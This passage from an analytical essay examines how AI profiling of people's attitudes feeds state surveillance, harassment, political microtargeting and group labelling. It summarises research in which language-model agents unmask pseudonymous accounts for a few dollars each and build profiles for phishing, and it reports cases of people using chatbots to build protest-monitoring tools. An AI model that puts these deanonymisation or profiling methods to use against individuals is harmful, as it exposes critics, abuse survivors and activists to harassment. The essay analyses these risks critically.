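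None of this gives the government power to deport citizens for their opinions. ICE's plan to count negative references covers posts by citizens as well as foreigners, which raises a separate First Amendment question.

### Earlier American administrations

Under Barack Obama, the US Department of Homeland Security began to test social media screening of immigrants and visa applicants, and it expanded the tests after a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. In 2017 the department's inspector general criticised these pilots for lacking any clear way to measure success. One automated search tool had done worse than staff who looked up applicants' accounts by hand, so officials judged it unsuitable.

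Under Donald Trump's first administration, ICE then sought an algorithm that would use social media posts to predict whether a visitor would be a "positively contributing member of society". Machine-learning researchers objected to the plan in 2017, pointing out that nobody could define this trait well enough to train a model on it. A model can learn to tell Democrats from Republicans because people state their party, but there is no comparable list of people known to have contributed positively to society. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that ICE staff ended up doing the monitoring manually.

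In 2019 the State Department started requiring most visa applicants to list their social media accounts, and it kept the rule under Joe Biden. According to the Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring*, the government also runs visa applications through the Department of Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System, a large screening database.

ICE also used commercial software under both presidents. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023), a form on which the agency describes a project to its privacy office, covers one such product, Giant Oak Search Technology. In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that ICE had used it to help analysts find posts that were "derogatory" to the United States. This was a mixed system, in which the software ranked material and staff could review and judge it.

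US agencies kept collecting people's social media usernames from one administration to the next, though their tools and targets changed. The Biden administration did not use them to arrest campus protesters for their opinions, but it left the next administration a database of visa applicants' usernames.

### Monitoring by other governments

China is the clearest example of a government acting on automated flags. Police in Xinjiang, a region where many Uyghurs and other Muslims live, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones and officials' home visits and flags people as suspicious. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, whom the platform had flagged. The reasons for flagging them included using a virtual private network to get around internet censorship, studying the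 Quran without state permission and having relatives whom the police distrusted. Officials then decided what to do with each person.

Much of what the platform flagged was ordinary behaviour that someone in the police had decided to treat as a sign of disloyalty. Flagging it took only a simple rule, not a language model. The harm was enormous because the state applied the rule to a whole population and can detain people without trial.

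Language models could extend such monitoring to critics abroad. In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that seemed to come from China. The users had asked ChatGPT to help debug code and write sales material for a tool that would collect posts about protests in Western countries from X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms. OpenAI found signs that the tool itself ran on other companies' models, including a version of Meta's Llama. According to the sales material, the tool sent its findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI could not confirm that claim, so the case is only weak evidence that any government was using the tool, though it is good evidence that somebody was building it.

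OpenAI published more examples in October 2025. One user asked for help planning a "probe" that would search social media for political, ethnic and religious content for a government client. Another, whom OpenAI linked to a Chinese government body, asked ChatGPT to find out who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government. The company said the model returned only public information. It banned the accounts, but people who run a freely available model on their own computers cannot be banned in this way.

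Democracies besides the United States also monitor social media. Bennett cites a British police unit that scans online talk for signs of trouble. In the summer of 2024, false rumours about the killing of three girls in Southport helped to set off riots in which crowds attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. Police who look for warnings of such violence have a better case for monitoring than an agency that counts its critics. They can usually do it by looking at what people post and which places they mention, without scoring individuals. If calls to gather outside a particular hotel suddenly increase, for example, they can send officers there. They need names only to investigate people who have incited violence or organised an attack.

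### Whether people say less

A chilling effect occurs when people say less because they fear being watched or punished. It is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what people would have said otherwise. They have mostly asked people directly, run experiments or looked for changes in behaviour after a surveillance programme became public.

The most specific numbers on the current American policy come from the unions in the New York lawsuit, which surveyed their members and reported the results when they sued in October 2025. Of the members who knew about the government's monitoring, over 60% in the United Auto Workers and over 30% in the Communications Workers of America said they had changed what they did on social media because of it. Among noncitizen members, the figures were over 80% and over 40%.

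These numbers are large, and they come from unions that had an interest in them because they were about to use the survey in court. Members who felt strongly may also have been more likely to respond, and the percentages leave out members who hadn't heard of the programme. If half of a union's members had heard of it, for instance, and 60% of those had changed their behaviour, that would be 30% of all members. The gap between citizens and noncitizens is more informative than the totals, because the same bias would presumably affect both groups. Noncitizens, whom the government could deport, reported the larger change.

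Some people who ran little risk of arrest have reported censoring themselves because they thought the government was watching. In October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, the writers' organisation PEN America surveyed more than 500 of its American members. Of these, 28% said they had curtailed or avoided social media activity because they thought the government was watching, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular subject. PEN had campaigned against the surveillance, and its survey had no comparison group.

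In an experiment published in 2016, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State group. Some of them first saw a reminder that the government might monitor their online activity. Stoycheff then asked how willing they were to comment on the post, share it or like it. The reminder made some people less willing to speak up when they thought others disagreed with them. The effect was clearest among those who considered the surveillance justified, so it can't have come only from people who were already angry about it. Participants only reported what they would do, and may have behaved differently on their own accounts.

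Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, compared how often people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Snowden's revelations in June 2013. Views dropped immediately, and the longer-term trend changed too. This suggests that surveillance affects what people read as well as what they write. But other news about terrorism could also have changed the traffic, and the records can't show why any one reader stayed away.

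The testimony in *AAUP v. Rubio*, by contrast, shows motives but comes from very few people. Five professors, two of them citizens, described how the arrests had silenced them, their colleagues or their students. Veena Dubal, the AAUP's general counsel, said the association no longer heard from its noncitizen members.

The government can produce this effect without an accurate model, or even a working one. A student who reads that AI is reviewing visa holders' accounts has a reason to delete a post even if the review never takes place. Deleting it may not help much, because ICE's contractors can search for deleted posts, and Aldayel and Magdy's results suggest that the accounts a student follows would still reveal their stance.

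## Harassment and manipulation of individuals

A private harasser lacks ICE's database, agents and power to detain people, and can do little with a predicted label alone. To hurt someone over their supposed politics, the harasser has to know who the person is and have some way to reach them, such as an address, an employer or an open inbox. The harasser usually also wants others to join in, because one rude message is easier to ignore than four hundred.

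Suppose Ruth has a second account, under a made-up name, where she criticises her town's school board. In seconds, a model could label the account's owner an opponent of the board. As long as nobody can connect the account to Ruth, an angry supporter of the board can harass her only through that account.

### Finding the person behind a username

Deanonymisation means finding the real person behind a pseudonymous account. It used to require either hours of work by a skilled investigator or structured data, such as film ratings, that a program could compare. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do it from ordinary posts.

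The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who each person was. A model then removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and an AI agent with web search tried to work out who had written the comments. It identified 226 people correctly, named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. This means that 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision), and it correctly identified 67% of all the users (its recall). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

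A separate test worked in the other direction, starting with a known person and searching for their pseudonymous account. An employer who wanted to read Ruth's pseudonymous posts would also start with her known identity. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Language models summarised the accounts, compared the most likely matches with each profile and rated their own confidence. When the researchers counted only the most confident answers, so that 99% were right, the system found 45.1% of the people, or about 445. At the same precision, an older method adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix film ratings found 0.1%, or about one person.

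People who write more are much easier to match across accounts. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets, as if they came from two accounts, and tried to match the sets. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

These results probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide. Everyone in the Hacker News tests had linked their account to their real name, and people who do that have little reason to be careful in their comments. Lermen and colleagues say such users are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. For ethical reasons, they did not try to unmask anyone on Hacker News or Reddit who was trying to hide. Their closest test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. As far as the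 researchers could judge, the agent named 9 of the 33 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, but those scientists had been describing their own research.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold up better outside the laboratory than the recall, because an attacker can tell the system to answer only when it is sure. But in the LinkedIn test, every person really did have an account among the 89,000, and a real attacker can't count on that. The researchers give a formula for this, which has the same structure as the one for rare views:

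precision = (m × r) ÷ (m × r + m × w + (1 − m) × g)

Suppose a system correctly identifies 45% of the targets who are in its pool of candidates, matches 0.5% of them to the wrong person, and names somebody for 1% of the targets who aren't in the pool. Its precision, the share of its matches that are correct, is 99% if every target is in the pool, 83% if one in ten is, and 31% if one in a hundred is. An attacker can compensate by keeping only the surest matches. In calculations based on Reddit tests, a system could still find about 9% of the targets who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had one.

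A harasser may not care about precision. In a real campaign, the people named in the 25 wrong answers would have received abuse for comments they never wrote.

### Reaching the target and gathering a crowd

A real name often leads to an employer's phone number or an open social media page, so identifying someone makes them much easier to reach. Software can also help tailor messages to that person. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Heiding and others in which AI agents searched public information about people and built comprehensive profiles of 88% of them. The agents then used the profiles to write phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. People clicked the links in these emails about as often as those in emails written by human experts.

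A language model can write hundreds of hostile messages that seem to come from different people, but it is harder to automate a crowd of real participants, who can also phone an employer or turn up at a house. They will do that only if they know who the target is and believe that the target deserves it, and a public list of names sorted by view provides both.

### Lists from the right

Jennica Pounds, a software engineer in Utah, posts on X as DataRepublican. She became known in 2025 for AI tools that helped guide the spending cuts of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the US government. She told Deseret News (2025) that AI lets people take on entrenched systems they could not otherwise untangle.

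On 28 August 2026, Pounds launched the "DSA Explorer", a searchable map of people and groups with ties to the Democratic Socialists of America, a left-wing political organisation. The map shows a dense web of avatars joined by coloured lines, with a key to their ideologies (Alberty, 2026, *Utah's "DataRepublican" launches socialist tracker*). Pounds said it drew on more than a year of research, and she added a long disclaimer that it "may contain errors".

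Three days later she announced a second map, of more than 7,000 blogs on Noblogs, an anonymous blogging service popular with anarchists and antifascists. A user called ransomnote (2026) reposted the announcement as *Introducing Data_Republican's interactive map*. Pounds wrote that she had copied the whole service and that every blog was "classified, geolocated, and searchable down to the verbatim quote". The map gives locations for more than 4,000 of the blogs, and visitors can zoom in on their own city. It labels many blogs "operational". Software probably did much of this sorting, since one person made the map in her spare time, but it is not clear how much a model decided or how often it was wrong.

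Pounds calls the DSA map a "personal project" made without government money or input. She presents the Noblogs map as exposing a militant network that had been "hiding in plain sight". Her supporters can fairly point out that the blogs were public and that the map quotes them directly.

Pounds's critics object mainly to her other job, at the Department of Defense, where she has worked since July 2026 in a role the department won't describe. According to Alberty, they see the DSA map as at best a federal employee's inappropriate use of sensitive political information, and at worst government spying on citizens.

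Part of the objection to the Noblogs map is that it appeared days after the State Department designated the Italian group that hosts the blogs as a terrorist entity, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon insider smears antifascists who unmasked Nazi terrorists later convicted by DOJ* (2026). The map therefore associates each blogger with a designated terrorist entity, whatever the blog is about. As the headline indicates, some of these antifascists had unmasked neo-Nazis who were later convicted. Their work is also the best argument that unmasking people can do some good.

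Alberty reports no harassment of anyone on the DSA map, so that harm is still only feared. The other project is more worrying, because *Pentagon Employee DataRepublican Posts Inside Info About Hacks Against the Far Left* (Frances, 2026) reports that a far-right hacker posts in tandem with Pounds's account about hacks against the left. Most of the bloggers are presumably still anonymous, but a map that gives a blogger's city leaves fewer candidates to check. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision rose from 55% with 89,000 candidates to 68% with 1,000.

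Older profiling methods have already led to documented harm. In 2025, most of the names that ICE analysts worked through came from Canary Mission's handmade profiles. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, an anonymous website called Expose Charlie's Murderers collected the names and employers of people its operators accused of celebrating. Members of the public sent in the names. The people named included Rachel Gilmore, a Canadian journalist who had not celebrated the killing but had written that she feared retaliation by Kirk's supporters. Gilmore said a flood of threats followed.

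Reuters later counted more than 600 Americans whom employers or officials had fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise punished over remarks about Kirk's death. The website was only one of several campaigns to expose such people, and some of them had cheered his murder, so not all 600 cases can be attributed to the website or to false labels. But the cases show that a crowd can quickly get people fired without using a classifier.

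### Lists from the left and from critics of Israel

Opponents of the Trump administration publish lists as well. *Mapping Musk's DOGE Team* (Puri, 2026) maps former DOGE staff in government agencies under the slogan "Bring them to justice". Track AIPAC, a website critical of the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC, tracks the lobby's money to American politicians. Neither profiles attitudes, because they sort people by job or donations rather than by inferred opinions. Public officials also have a weaker claim to be left alone than a student or a blogger. But Puri's slogan still invites readers to see everyone on the map as guilty.

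Another list came closer to profiling. In March 2025, 404 Media reported on Dogequest, a website that displayed what its makers said were the names, home addresses and phone numbers of Tesla owners in the United States. The site's cursor was a picture of a petrol bomb, and the makers offered to remove owners who proved that they had sold the car. They treated buying a Tesla as a sign of support for Musk, much as a model treats Ruth's electric truck as a sign that she is a Democrat, but many owners had bought their cars years before Musk worked for Trump. Vandals and arsonists were attacking Teslas at the time, but they didn't need a website to find one, so the attacks are weak evidence that the list caused harm.

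Some of the people who make lists have themselves been doxxed, meaning that someone published their identity or private details so that others could act against them. Pounds was anonymous until early 2025, when she wrote on X that someone had doxxed her and that she would give her name herself "rather than let others control the narrative", according to Blaze Media's *DataRepublican shatters doxxing threat by going public*. Track AIPAC's co-founder Kennedy also went public, and he says he did so after AIPAC began tagging him and posting his personal information, The New Arab reports in *'Track AIPAC' goes online as Democrats distance from pro-Israeli lobby group*. Both accounts come from the people concerned.

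### What changes when harassment gets cheaper

People did all of this by hand long before language models existed. In the best-documented cases above, volunteers found the targets and readers sent the threats. Lermen and colleagues partly accept this argument, saying that their agents use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice and that the main change is the cost.

But people are more likely to be targeted when identifying them takes less time and money. Suppose 200 people criticise the school board under made-up names, and an investigator needs three hours to identify each one. The job would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work, and few people are angry enough about a school board to do that. The investigator would probably go after only the best-known critic, and Ruth would be safe. Agents would cost $1 to $4 per person, or $200 to $800 in total. If they did as well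 as they did on Hacker News, which is optimistic, they would name about 134 of the critics correctly and about 15 people wrongly.

Harassment may not grow as fast as the cost of finding people falls, because finding people more cheaply does not make more people angry. A crowd that has 149 names instead of one also has to divide its attention, so most of the people named might receive little abuse.

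A single pursuer can endanger someone who depends on anonymity, and Lermen and colleagues include abuse survivors, whistleblowers and activists in this group. A violent former partner may have lacked only the skill or money to find the victim's account. A system that reduces the skill and money needed can be enough to expose the victim. Lermen and colleagues expect this kind of stalking and doxxing, but their evidence comes from experiments, and they report no case in which a harasser has used such a system.

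### Messages fitted to the reader

Profiles can also be used less visibly, to persuade people. A campaign against a new tax on trucks might write to one resident about church suppers and long country roads, and to her neighbour about the price of diesel. Cambridge Analytica claimed that tailoring messages this way works better than sending everyone the same one. To test this claim, researchers have to compare the tailored message with a good general message, because a tailored message can persuade more people than no message even if the tailoring adds nothing.

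Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive the more closely the adverts matched their openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a taste for new ideas. They measured the openness of people in Britain and asked them to rate adverts from Facebook on a scale from 1 to 5. A model had already scored the adverts for how much they should appeal to open people. When ChatGPT rewrote the adverts for more and less open readers, matching still raised the ratings, but by less than half as much.

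Simchon and colleagues call the effect small and estimate that better matching would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They count people as persuaded if they rate an advert above the midpoint of the scale, which isn't the same as changing their minds. The researchers defend this measure by citing a review that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes and intentions. At that level, many people could still rate an advert highly and ignore it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments with a similar gap, in which changes to a chatbot's style affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change how much they gave to charity.

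In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured people's views directly. GPT-4 wrote messages for some participants using details they had supplied, such as age, religion and party. Other participants read either a message fitted to the wrong details or the best general message GPT-4 could write. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people towards the position it argued for, compared with a control group.

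| Issue | Fitted to the reader | Best general message | Fitted to the wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average of all four | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The general message did better on average, though the difference could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 nine details about a person instead of one didn't significantly help either. Messages fitted to the wrong details were significantly less persuasive than the general one, at about half its effect. A campaign that had falsely labeled Ruth a "Democrat" might therefore persuade her better with the general message.

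Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of each group. Teeny and Matz warned that finding no advantage from tailoring did not prove that AI can't make it work. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected later experiments to find an advantage. They had also cited an earlier study by Tappin and others, which found that targeting helped only on some issues.

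The most widely quoted evidence for tailoring arguments to individuals is weaker than it first appeared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a human or GPT-4 online, and some of their opponents were given basic facts about them. Compared with a human who lacked those facts, GPT-4 with them raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81.2%. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 the facts therefore raised the odds by roughly 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219).

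The original article called that gain statistically significant. In their *Author Correction* of September 2026, Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation error. The corrected gain was 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% loss to a 127.6% gain, so the experiment can't show that tailoring helped. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published the following month, still gives the uncorrected 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data.

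A much larger experiment did find that personalisation made models more persuasive, but only slightly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They personalised the conversations in three ways, including giving the model a person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. This added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion on average, and never more than 1. A plain instruction to be persuasive moved people by 8.34 points, and telling a model to pack its argument with facts and evidence added another 2.29. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A propagandist may therefore persuade people more effectively by lying to everyone than by tailoring messages to individuals.

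Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that tailored messages were associated with slightly larger changes in people's views, with an estimate of 0.08 compared with 0.38 for calls to action on the same scale. These are correlations, and tailoring may be easier for a model when the person is already talking freely and willing to listen.

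All these experiments share a weakness because the researchers paid people to read the message or hold the conversation, whereas Ruth can close the window. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this matters. They built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it. For eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their stated view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then one openly persuasive conversation.

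Eight weeks of quiet argument from the chatbot moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the eight-week group never saw the subject come up. Those with more chances for it to come up heard more of the argument but were no more persuaded. This group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

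Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have fixed opinions, so a covert campaign on abortion or immigration would probably be less persuasive. But they also told the chatbot to be restrained and didn't use a model trained to persuade. They point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

These experiments don't cover fraud. A fraudster can profit from a single click without changing anyone's politics, so a detailed profile may be more useful in a phishing email than in an advert. The experiments also don't test the danger Becker and colleagues warned of, that someone could use doctored stories to make a person more extreme. The persuaders in most of these studies were trying to win people over to a position, and Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against what its users believed. If Ruth already distrusts the school board, a false story about it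 doesn't need to change her views nearly as much.

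## How labels create in-groups and out-groups

Harassers and persuaders mostly use divisions that people already feel. Profiling can also create new ones, because software that sorts people has to assign each person to a group, and anyone who sees the result may treat people according to their assigned group.

### A side for everyone

A classifier with only two categories has no label for people who fit neither. Suppose a town's views on a truck tax run from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour), with most people near the middle. A classifier that divides the town at 50 puts a woman at 49 and her neighbour at 51 in opposite groups, and puts the neighbour in the same group as someone at 95.

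Dividing people into supporters and opponents also makes the town look more polarized than it is. If views follow the usual bell-shaped curve, they form a single cluster, with 38% of people within half a standard deviation of the middle (a standard deviation measures how widely the views are spread). The average supporter and the average opponent are still 1.6 standard deviations apart, which can be mistaken for a split into two camps.

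Using only two labels also hides other differences between people. Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens (2022), in *Classification without (Proper) Representation*, searched English-language Reddit comments from 2005 to 2019 for signs of users' politics. Some users displayed a political tag beside their name, some had written a statement such as "I only vote Republican", and many more had only commented in partisan forums. The researchers labelled all of them either conservative or liberal, partly because they had too little information for finer categories.

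| Sign of the user's politics | Conservatives | Liberals | Share conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag beside the username | 12,185 | 4,266 | 74% |
| Statement in a comment | 12,542 | 17,961 | 41% |
| Comments in partisan forums | 343,773 | 183,102 | 65% |

Whether Reddit's political users lean right or left therefore depends on how a researcher finds them. People who commented in partisan forums wrote substantially more toxic replies (ones with insults, threats or profanity) than people who had merely stated a preference. Of those who commented in partisan forums, 0.2% later changed sides, compared with 2.8% of those who had stated a preference.

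Alkiek and colleagues trained a text classifier on users with tags. On a ranking scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.71 on other users with tags but only 0.55 on political users in general, for whom the best model scored 0.60. The classifier had mostly learned how one kind of partisan writes. Someone who sees "conservative" beside a name may picture a forum regular who insults people, even if the person has only mentioned once how they vote.

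Some users would not have fit any single label. Alkiek and colleagues found 2,076 who changed affiliation after at least a year, apparently in good faith. Another 5,524 declared opposing affiliations within 90 days. These users were unusually active and argumentative, and the researchers think they were provocateurs.

### Groups in a random network

Clustering programs divide a network, such as who retweets whom, into groups with many ties inside them and few between them, without needing categories in advance. But a program built to find two groups returns two groups, even if the people in the network have nothing to disagree about.

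In a hypothetical sourdough forum, Ruth and five other members form a circle in which each person talks only to the two people beside them, which makes six ties. If the members were split at random into two groups of three, an average of 3.6 ties would cross between the groups. A program that looks for the fewest crossings will instead split the circle into two groups of three neighbors, with only two ties crossing. The other four ties are inside the groups, so the forum seems to have two factions. Three different splits do this equally well, so Ruth's "faction" depends on which one the program returns.

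Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, found the same problem in common measures of polarisation, which split a network in two and calculate how separate the halves are. They tested eight of these measures on random networks, including shuffled copies of real Twitter networks in which each user kept the same number of ties, but to randomly chosen users. The shuffling removed any political camps, yet all eight measures still rated random networks as polarised.

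One widely used measure of polarisation estimates how likely a reader who wanders from account to account is to stay in the half of the network where they started. Scores run from 0 (no polarisation) to 1 (the maximum). For a hashtag about a British election debate in 2015, the score was 0.57, and shuffled copies of the network averaged 0.27, so the number of users and ties explained about half of the score. For #translaw, a hashtag from the 2019 Finnish election, the score was 0.68 and the shuffled copies averaged 0.74. These high scores are probably due to a few very popular accounts, which can keep the wandering reader in one half even when there are no camps.

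Some networks do contain real camps. The debate network scored twice as high as its shuffled copies. Salloum and colleagues recommend making this comparison every time. In a test on 203 networks, it improved the measures' ability to tell polarised networks from unpolarised ones by 38% to 220%. Anyone who clusters accounts can do the same check, but a consultant selling a client two clusters of voters has little reason to mention that clustering a random network would also have produced two.

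These tests assess whole networks, so they don't measure how many people a clustering program puts in the wrong group, and in a network without camps there is no right group.

### Who chooses the categories

People usually choose the categories, or at least how many there are, before the software runs. Lee and colleagues limited their models to two labels, Democrat and Republican. ICE had its contractors search for references to itself, so a person with complicated views on immigration becomes a "negative reference".

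Researchers have to make such choices too. Alkiek and colleagues listed 24 partisan forums and left out r/the_donald because it attracted a broader set of users. They explain this choice in their paper, but a recruiter who reads "conservative" in a screening report gets no explanation.

The choice of subject matters at least as much as the choice of categories. Someone could sort the people of Ruth's town by their views on the school board, their church or the kind of truck they drive. Most of these differences cause no trouble because nobody keeps lists of them. Readers of a published list learn which difference to look for, and whoever pays for the list usually chooses that difference.

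Some labels describe groups that already exist. Many Americans call themselves Democrats or Republicans, so a correct party label mostly describes a group they had already joined. But psychologists have known for more than fifty years that people can also start to favour a group that somebody has just made up.

### Favouring a group that means nothing

In 1970 and 1971, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published experiments on how little it takes to make people favour a group. They tested boys of 14 and 15 from a school near Bristol. In one experiment the boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, and in another they chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he was in, such as the overestimators or the Klee group, but they had assigned the groups at random.

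Each boy then sat alone and divided points, worth small sums of money, between two other boys. He knew only their code numbers and which groups they were in, and he could not give himself anything. He had to pick one pair of numbers from a printed series. In one series, the first number went to a boy from his own group and the second to a boy from the other group:

7 and 1, 8 and 3, 9 and 5, 10 and 7, 11 and 9, 12 and 11, 13 and 13, 14 and 15, 15 and 17, 16 and 19, 17 and 21, 18 and 23, 19 and 25

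A boy who wanted the most for his own group would choose 19 for its member and 25 for the other group's, which also gave the two the highest total. A boy who wanted to be fair would choose 13 for each. But the boys tended towards the other end of the series, where their own group got less but still more than the other group. In 1973 Michael Billig and Tajfel told participants that they had been grouped by chance, and they still favoured their own group.

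Later researchers have repeated the result many times but disagree about the explanation. Tajfel came to think that people take some of their self-respect from their groups and so want those groups to do better than others. Critics replied that participants given two groups and a sheet of payments may just do what they guess the experimenter expects. Others suspected that participants favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them in return. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this in 1993 by paying participants a fixed sum, so that nobody could return a favour, and the favouritism disappeared.

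Minimal group experiments, which divide people by arbitrary labels, are good evidence that a label can make people more generous to their own group, but weak evidence that it makes them want to hurt the other. When Amélie Mummendey and colleagues asked people in 1992 to share out bursts of unpleasant noise, the bias towards their own group mostly vanished.

Tajfel's experiments also differ from profiling in who sees the label. Tajfel told the boys which group they were in, but Ruth doesn't know that a printout lists her as a Democrat. The canvasser is in the boys' position, because he knows his own side and sees a group beside a name he doesn't recognise.

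Knowing someone's politics can also affect judgements that have nothing to do with politics. *Epistemic spillovers* describes a study in which people sorted meaningless shapes called "blaps". Participants could learn how well others did the task and what their political views were. They preferred to consult people who shared their politics and took more notice of what they said, apparently because they wrongly believed these people were better at sorting blaps.

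Learning from similar people can be sensible. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* presents a mathematical model of a diverse population in which people who learn from their own group can do better than people who copy whoever seems successful. But that is a poor reason for a Republican to prefer another Republican's opinion about which shapes are "blaps", a task unrelated to politics.

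### Seeing a stranger's party

Real party labels affect what people do online. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues set up eight Twitter accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary people. The account descriptions were identical except that half supported the Democrats and half the Republicans, some strongly and some mildly. The accounts followed 842 people who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, and the researchers counted how many followed back.

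People were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that supported their own party as one that supported the other party, a gap of about 9 percentage points. Democrats and Republicans behaved alike, and how strongly the account supported its party made no significant difference. The researchers had planned to follow 6,000 people, but Twitter stopped their accounts after two days.

This experiment also relied on attitude profiling. The researchers estimated each person's party from the left-leaning and right-leaning websites the person had linked to. But nobody else saw those estimates, and people responded to the labels that accounts displayed about themselves.

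People seem to favor their own political side when following accounts back mainly because of how they feel about being connected to a person from one side or the other, and less because they expect to agree with the posts. *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media* (Mosleh, Martel and Rand, 2024) tested this by adding accounts that were openly bots but posted the same kind of news as the human-looking accounts. In early 2023, the study's accounts followed 3,013 people. People were 17.9 percentage points more likely to follow back their own side than the other side when the account looked human, but only about 4.7 points more likely when it was openly a bot. The wish for agreeable posts therefore seems to explain about a quarter of the gap.

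The same experiment included politically neutral accounts. Compared with how they treated these, people favoured their own side about as much as they avoided the other, which goes further than the in-group favouritism of Tajfel's boys. In a follow-up survey of 990 people, those who liked their own party more were more willing to follow back its supporters, and those who disliked the other party or disagreed with it more were less willing to follow back that party's supporters.

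Blocking is a clearer sign of rejection than not following back. In an experiment on about 2,000 people, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) found in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* that people were 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own. The gap was 5.7 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 6% and 0.5%, and most people blocked neither. In a second experiment, on about 4,000 people, roughly 9% blocked accounts from the other party and 2% blocked neutral accounts. People blocked neutral accounts about as rarely as accounts from their own party.

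In both experiments, Democrats blocked Republicans more than Republicans blocked Democrats. This difference was much smaller in a survey where Martel and colleagues showed people profiles with no posts, so the posts probably caused most of it. Even without posts, people blocked profiles from the other party about three times as often as neutral ones.

Several American experiments and one in Brazil have also found that people tend to follow back accounts on their own political side. But *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* found, in both a field experiment and a survey, that people were not significantly more likely to reply to a correction from someone who shared their politics. They were more likely to reply if they had already had friendly contact with the person who corrected them.

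### Labels in a conversation

A label may matter more when people need to learn from each other. In *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) asked Americans to interpret climate information from NASA. They put participants in networks with equal numbers of conservatives and liberals and showed each person their network neighbours' average answer. Both sides became substantially more accurate, and the difference between their beliefs disappeared.

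In other versions of the experiment, the researchers displayed the two parties' logos or revealed the neighbours' politics. Both reduced the learning, and the two sides could end up as far apart as before. The logos gave no information about the neighbours, so reminding people that there are two sides was enough to have this effect.

Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, tested labels in longer conversations. They paid Democrats and Republicans to try a chat app, without telling them it would pair them with someone from the other party. The pairs discussed immigration or gun control by text over a week. The app either showed the partner's true party, showed no party, or falsely labeled the partner as a member of the participant's own party. A comparison group wrote an essay on the same subject.

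Afterwards, the researchers measured disagreement over policy and affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more polarisation fell among people who chatted than among people who wrote the essay.

| What the app said about the partner | Fall in polarisation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The true party | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
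| The participant's own party, falsely | 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.48 |
| Nothing | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 |

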